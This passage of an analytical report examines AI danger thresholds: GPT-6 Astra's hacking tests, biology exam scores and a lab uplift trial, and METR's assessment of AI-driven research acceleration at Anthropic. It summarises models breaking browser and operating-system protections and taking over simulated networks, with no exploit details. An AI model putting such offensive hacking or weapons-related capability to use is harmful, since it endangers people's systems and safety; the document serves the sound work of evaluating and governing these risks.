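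The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from a test by OpenAI's own security experts. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it without suggesting ideas. Astra had the source code and could use up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the normal defences. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it took full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

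Irregular's results fit the threshold less well. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a common database, a browser and a mobile device, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target. For the browser attack, Irregular had switched off one of the main protections. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI may have given Astra more time and more helpers than Irregular did, which would explain some of the difference. But one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously. This was sensible, because a failed attack in a test does not prove that a more determined attacker would also fail.

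A warning based on programming alone could have missed the danger. The OpenAI system card also describes a test in which models debug problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve in their own work. Astra solved 32 of 41, which was below the threshold that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI research. OpenAI did not design that threshold to detect hacking, but the result shows that a model can reach the top level for hacking while scoring below the threshold on a closely related programming test.

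Later evidence supports OpenAI's decision. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no planted weaknesses. Both Astra models took it over in every run they completed, while Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But no security team was watching the network, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to act in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

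Simulations are not the only evidence of what these models can do, because AI models also entered real outside systems during tests in 2026.

### Which companies had a threshold for hacking?

OpenAI had decided in advance what level of hacking skill would call for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic had not. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, notes that Anthropic said at the time that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The table of capability thresholds in version 3.4 of the policy has no row that covers hacking.

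Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it does not intend the policy to be comprehensive and wants to keep it focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. This explains why the table is short, but not why it omits hacking. Because the policy had no cyber threshold when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, outsiders had no published standard for predicting that decision or judging whether a later model should also be withheld.

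A written threshold still leaves a lot to judgement. In April, Mythos Preview could exploit every major operating system and browser, and it had needed no human help after the first request to find almost all of the flaws it found. That seems very close to OpenAI's first condition for Critical, a label OpenAI applied to Astra almost five months later. But the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. Two careful evaluators could have disagreed about whether the model was Critical, because the threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be.

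OpenAI's lower threshold, High, gave a clearer warning, and it was based on a measure of hacking itself. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, six months before it said Astra might be Critical. But the tests behind the High level could not show how close models were to Critical. By September, OpenAI had retired those tests because the newest models were scoring near the maximum.

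## Do biology test scores predict help with weapons?

Evaluators can measure a model's hacking skill by letting it attack a simulated network. Nobody can responsibly do the same for biological weapons, so evaluators use substitutes: exam questions, computer-based design tasks, and laboratory work with harmless materials. AI models have beaten most human experts on the exams since early 2025. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet.

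### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is one of the most widely used exams. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment has failed, and some include images. Many draw on *tacit knowledge*, which people usually pick up in the lab and not from books. SecureBio chose methods that are useful for both medicine and weapons but left out openly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can help to make a weapon.

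Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false ones. Epoch AI reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

The strict scoring exaggerates both how poorly the experts did and how far AI outscored them. Suppose a question has seven statements and errors are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 81% of the time will get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.81⁷), while someone who is right about 92% of the statements will get 56% of the questions. The gap between the experts and the best models is roughly that size.

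The scores below for 2024 and 2025 come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the later ones from SecureBio's own testing, including SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*:

| | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties | | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
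| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |

In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. A year later, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test.

Open-weight models now score at a similar level. SecureBio released a revised test of 279 questions in July 2026, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no images. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table because the questions differ.

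Even within biology, the virology test may not predict how well a model does on other tasks. In the same report, Reflection AI's own model, Beam, tied for third on the virology questions but came eleventh when the models had to use software to design pieces of DNA. The design test had only ten targets, so its ranking is rough.

### What experts said a high score would mean

A score of 44% or 54% is hard to interpret unless we know how much it should change an estimate of danger. Experts estimated this in 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000.

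The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked about 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI could do that, the median expert would put the risk at 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio checked and found that o3 had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

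A forecast like this is a strong way to interpret a narrow score, because the experts named the test and the standard, and said how much they would revise their estimate, while the result still seemed years away.

The experts' answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 5, because going from 0.3% to 1.5% multiplies the odds by that much. Paul Christiano's forecasts for an Olympiad gold in mathematics implied a ratio of only about 2 for transformative AI. The experts therefore considered the virology result a stronger sign of the danger they were asked about than Christiano considered the gold a sign of transformative AI.

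A person who held both the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates could have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the top team by early 2026, because 20% × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. The medians of a group need not fit together this way. If AI did match the team, a forecaster who had thought it unlikely would learn both that AI can help with virology and that AI is progressing faster than expected. The 1.5% probably reflects both.

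The experts also expected precautions to reduce the risk substantially. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but at 0.4% if developers also kept the leading models closed and made their safeguards hard to bypass, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Given the 2026 scores of open-weight models, keeping the leading models closed is likely to help less unless developers filter biology out of the training data.

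### A trial with real laboratory work

Researchers need to watch people work to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Earlier hands-on studies mostly had ten or fewer participants or were short. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger study, a randomised controlled trial in which chance decided who got AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

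The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

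The tasks followed the general process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus and were separate exercises rather than one continuous project. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants got a goal, a stocked laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

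| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| What forecasters had expected | 12% | 27% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure. AI seemed to help with growing cells, where the group that had it also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly.

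There are other signs of modest help. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

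The trial was also too small, given how hard the tasks turned out to be. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant result if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The trial is therefore good evidence against the enormous uplift that the exam scores might suggest, but only weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

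Novices did far better with AI on tasks done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 with programming experience did the longer computing tasks. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On some tests, the novices with AI beat the experts.

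### Why so little help from such high scores?

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill. A chatbot can describe how to keep a cell culture free of contamination, but the user still has to do it and notice when the cells look unhealthy. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work.

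But one of the trial's results counts against this explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the participants managed it without AI. They did much worse at joining pieces of DNA, which is partly done at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for this task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND study published in November 2026. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method of joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so about four in five appeared to have failed at the bench.

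Many of those 56 had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials. If good advice had given all of them a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers. But it shows how much the results could change when a newer model fixes one weak stage.

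Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift. Their evidence comes from old transcripts and computer tests, so it shows that the advice has improved, but does not yet show that beginners finish more often.

The participants' own skill with AI mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. In an exam, the model gets a precise question written by an expert in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced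 that it would have helped.

Even the models of autumn 2026 have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory project, a skill that exams rarely test. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a point where the scientists had to make that decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The criteria came from what the scientists had decided, so the test may have penalised some reasonable alternatives. The agents usually interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

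Only an expert could supply that hint, so AI may be more useful to trained biologists than to the novices in these trials. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that the model gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks, although they still had to supply judgement. A trial with novices cannot measure how much AI helps experts, and a trial with experts would be harder to run because skilled teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

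### How the trial changed the forecasts

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%.

The same people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. By then, o3 had already matched the top team of virologists, the event that was supposed to raise the estimate to 1.5%.

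A different panel answered largely different questions, so nobody necessarily went back on an earlier forecast. The forecasters may have believed that developers' new safeguards had offset much of the added risk, as the earlier study said safeguards could. Or they may have given the test less weight once a model had passed it, which advance forecasts are meant to prevent. Either way, the 1.5% is better read as expert opinion from early 2025 than as a measurement of today's risk.

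When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, their median forecast for the outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

That is a little over twice the original figure, while the earlier panel multiplied its estimate by five for an exam result. Success in a laboratory is much closer to the danger than success in an exam, so it should raise the estimate more. This suggests that the first panel gave the exam result too much weight, or that the second gave the laboratory result too little. For a 2026 repeat, the forecasters expected only about 7% of the AI group to succeed.

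### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe

In May 2025, while the trial was still being prepared, Anthropic had to decide what the scores meant. It released Claude Opus 4 under *AI Safety Level 3* (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others make its weights harder to steal.

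Anthropic later explained that, because Opus 4 did better on its tests, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make a weapon. It did not say that the model could do so. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". The policy requires the stronger protections if a model reaches the threshold or if Anthropic has not established that the model is far enough below it.

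Biology exams are much better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model passes by outscoring experts, and that 95% of models able to help a novice make a weapon would pass, along with 60% of models unable to do so. If an evaluator initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being able to help, a fail lowers that estimate to about 1.4%, but a pass raises it only to about 15%. The same pattern holds for any exam where passing is necessary for the dangerous ability but far from sufficient.

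Until 2025, developers relied mainly on low scores for reassurance. Once models began to outscore the experts, developers lost that reassurance and had nothing yet to replace it. Opus 4 had not been shown to be either safe or dangerous, and Anthropic had decided in advance to treat such a model as if it were dangerous.

The trial does not prove this choice wrong. Participants could use Opus 4, among other models, and four-fifths of them were studying science or a related subject, so they were close to the people Anthropic had in mind. The result makes it less likely that Opus 4 gave such people much practical help. But it could not rule out a doubling of their success, and it came out nine months after Anthropic had to decide.

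The delay is hard to avoid. One of the trial's senior authors wrote for METR (2026) that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that AI companies released four leading models during it. He recommended running a new trial about every six months to check what the exam scores mean, and having safeguards ready before any trial shows a need for them. Anthropic had worked in this order. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing the protections when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

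Precaution blocks some legitimate scientists, who get caught by filters for dangerous biology, and it makes the alarm less informative. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that its tests could no longer rule out the danger, which is much less significant than a finding that the danger had arrived. A rule already triggered by doubt will also not be triggered again if evidence of danger later appears. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still listed extra safeguards for biology, but a reader cannot tell from the safeguards alone whether the risk had grown since Opus 4.

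## Is faster AI research the strongest warning sign?

Skill at AI research could bring every kind of AI danger closer, while skill at hacking or biology brings only one kind closer, because faster research would produce better models sooner, whatever they turned out to be good at. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research makes as much progress in months as would take many years at the current rate.

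Faster progress would also shorten the notice that other warning signs give. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method could have predicted a rise in MMLU scores about a year ahead. If AI improved twice as fast, the same method would give developers only about six months to prepare safeguards.

Improvement at AI research is therefore probably the most important gain to watch, but also one of the hardest to recognise. Progress can speed up for reasons other than automation, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. Both problems mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research.

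### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic added AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It thought this skill could lead to rapid, unpredictable advances and might also be an early warning that AI could soon automate research in other fields. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, gives energy, robotics and weapons development as examples of these fields. For now, Anthropic evaluates AI research but not research in other fields, because AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

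The company considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost.

For the other test to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

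The policy explains what it means by doubling with an example about *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses 3 times as much computation in a normal year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two normal years into one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

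The example doesn't say where the extra growth comes from. If computation still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply all of it:

| | Normal year | Doubled pace, with normal growth in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3 times | 3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 27 times |
| Effective compute | 9 times | 81 times |

A 27-fold gain is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so automation would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. This is one reason Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

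Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is meant to detect the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help even more. The July revision excludes cases in which progress is steady but would have been much slower without AI, because AI would only be offsetting a slowdown and the trend might continue. AI could therefore be doing a large share of the research without meeting the threshold.

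### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

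METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that testers can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

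The main evidence that METR could publish was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates depend on how one analyses it:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

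*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The public scores alone are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

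METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow starting period makes later progress look faster, which Anthropic's policy tries to avoid by using the fastest sustained period for comparison.

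Including the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These models also make it unlikely that Anthropic made a single jump, with its Mythos models, and then returned to its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that this had happened.

However, the data could also fit a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, replotted METR's graph and found that it matched a one-time gain from Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If so, Anthropic had sped up substantially but had not reached its own threshold.

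### How METR judged the cause

Even if the doubling were certain, AI might not have caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible, but thought that other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It estimated that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but described this estimate as subjective and very uncertain.

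The interviews show how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. AI was mostly helping people with their research. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life".

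The 80% figure matters for the threshold. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the other changes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, and AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. The pace would then be double what it was in the past but less than double what Anthropic would be achieving now without AI, and the policy requires both comparisons.

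Readers cannot check how METR reached its estimate of 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It cut estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

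METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

Bot Mutiny lists other limits on METR's independence. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

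The result surprised people who had followed the subject closely, which makes it less likely that METR found only what it expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Why METR had criticised an earlier report

Anthropic had been publishing its own assessments of automated research since February 2026. In the first, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it.

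Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse, and its questions badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered the results weak evidence about the overall risk because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

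METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which concentrated on full automation of research even though AI could speed research up a great deal while people still did part of the work. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. It recommended that Anthropic publish more leading indicators.

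Anthropic gave more attention to acceleration in its next report, in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. In the public version of the report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

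METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

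Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July, but nobody could have measured the difference between an acceleration factor of 1.97 and one of 2. METR's later estimate from the AECI has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that waits for convincing evidence of a factor above 2 could wait until the true acceleration is much larger. When a tripwire depends on such an uncertain quantity, it matters a great deal whether the company acts when crossing is plausible or only when it is probable.

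### Meeting the threshold in advance

Anthropic moved towards declaring the threshold met over three versions of its prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares them. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

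On 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, though this assessment is uncertain. Anthropic also says the model does not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff.

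The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy lets the company declare a doubling that it either observes or expects, so Anthropic could believe that Mythos 5.2 had not met the test and still expect its successors to meet it.

This makes the threshold more useful as an early warning, because the research behind a model is finished by the time its benchmark scores show faster progress. If Anthropic had waited for the scores, the models that produced them would already have been helping to build the next generation. But an expectation is harder to check than a score. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the redactions removed its forecasts from METR's assessment. Anthropic also wrote that it was still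 assessing the underlying data, so outsiders cannot tell from its warning how close the danger is.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speedup

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress alone. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra uses three steps to estimate a speedup of about ten times.

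Cotra first separates algorithms from computing power, treating effective compute as the product of the two and assuming that AI has sped up only the algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress has to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual to double overall progress. The figure is 3 if the two normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, and 2.5 if algorithms normally contribute two-thirds of progress. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

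Next comes the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally and combine in a *Cobb–Douglas function*, a standard formula in economics:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour) × √(computing power for experiments)

If AI increases only research labour, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much.

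The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and each new one takes more work. Hiring and growth in computing power had kept up with this at the old pace, but a faster pace needs labour to grow faster too. After several months of accelerated progress, the speedup would have to be higher than it was at the start, and Cotra estimates it at about tenfold.

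Cotra stresses that a tenfold speedup is worth more than ten times as many staff. The estimate means that each researcher would achieve in one day what would otherwise take them ten. Ten people have to divide the work and coordinate, and they cannot do ten days of one person's thinking in a day.

The answer depends heavily on the equal weights in the second step. The share given to labour is an exponent in the formula, and with a share *a*, the required speedup is the increase in algorithmic progress raised to the power 1/*a*. Without the allowance for harder ideas, the results are:

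| Increase in algorithmic progress | Labour share of 0.3 | Labour share of 0.5 (Cotra) | Labour share of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |

METR's uncertainty about the pace of progress also makes the researchers' speedup uncertain. If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally, progress at 1.3 times the old pace requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast. Progress at 3 times the old pace, the top of METR's range, requires algorithms to improve 5 times as fast and researchers to work 25 times as fast. Cotra accepts that a researcher speedup substantially above or below ten times is plausible.

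If researchers are not working several times faster, then either AI has not doubled the pace of progress or one of the calculation's assumptions is wrong. Independent evidence about how much AI speeds up researchers' work is therefore a useful check on the argument.

### Are the researchers really ten times faster?

Anthropic's employees gave an estimate close to Cotra's. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. METR called this very loose evidence. People who save hours on writing code may forget the time they spend waiting for a training run, and those who feel they benefit most may be the most likely to vote. The match with Cotra's figure should add little confidence, especially as the formula could have given anything from about 3 to 39.

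Other estimates made earlier in the year were far lower:

- *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.
- Anthropic then reported that employees using Mythos Preview put its benefit at about 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a true fourfold speedup very unlikely.

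According to Redwood Research, such a claim would mean that Anthropic is indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff have no AI but can do four hours of work, meetings included, in every hour that passes. An employee answering a quick poll has probably not applied such a demanding standard.

The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code a day as they once had. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. This assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

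Speeding up one part of a job has limited value if the rest stays the same. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on code and AI makes that part 8 times faster. Work that took 8 hours now takes 4 hours for everything else and half an hour for the code, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times faster overall. They could gain more by choosing projects with more coding in them, or by running experiments that used to take too long, as the researcher METR interviewed did. To make the researcher ten times faster, though, AI would have to speed up nearly everything they do, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

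These figures make it hard to accept that the speedup has been tenfold for long, but they don't rule out Cotra's estimate, since models improved quickly between spring and October. A smaller speedup would fit METR's evidence if the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 than 2, or if something besides AI explains more of that acceleration.

### Another explanation for the faster pace

The leading alternative is a change in how Anthropic trains its models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread the pseudonymous writer started in 2024, contains a response to METR's assessment based on the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

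According to nostalgebraist, the doubling of the industry's pace after reasoning models arrived in 2024 came from an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then held the record for some time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace doubled and they overtook OpenAI's. So each company sped up once, by a similar amount, but the industry's record did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

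This objection is serious because the pace of progress has already doubled at least once without automated research. Coding agents were much too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. A doubled pace is therefore only modest evidence, on its own, that AI is now driving the research. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits the idea that Anthropic was partly catching up.

METR would agree with part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI were important in late 2025. But it thinks AI was the main reason progress stayed fast for the following year. The redactions hide METR's reasons, so readers cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's.

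Results in 2027 should help settle the question. If the cause was a new way of training, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at roughly the new pace, or slow down as the method matures. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the scores should keep accelerating without a matching increase in computing power. The evidence would be even stronger if other companies' scores also accelerated as they began to use equally capable models in their own research.

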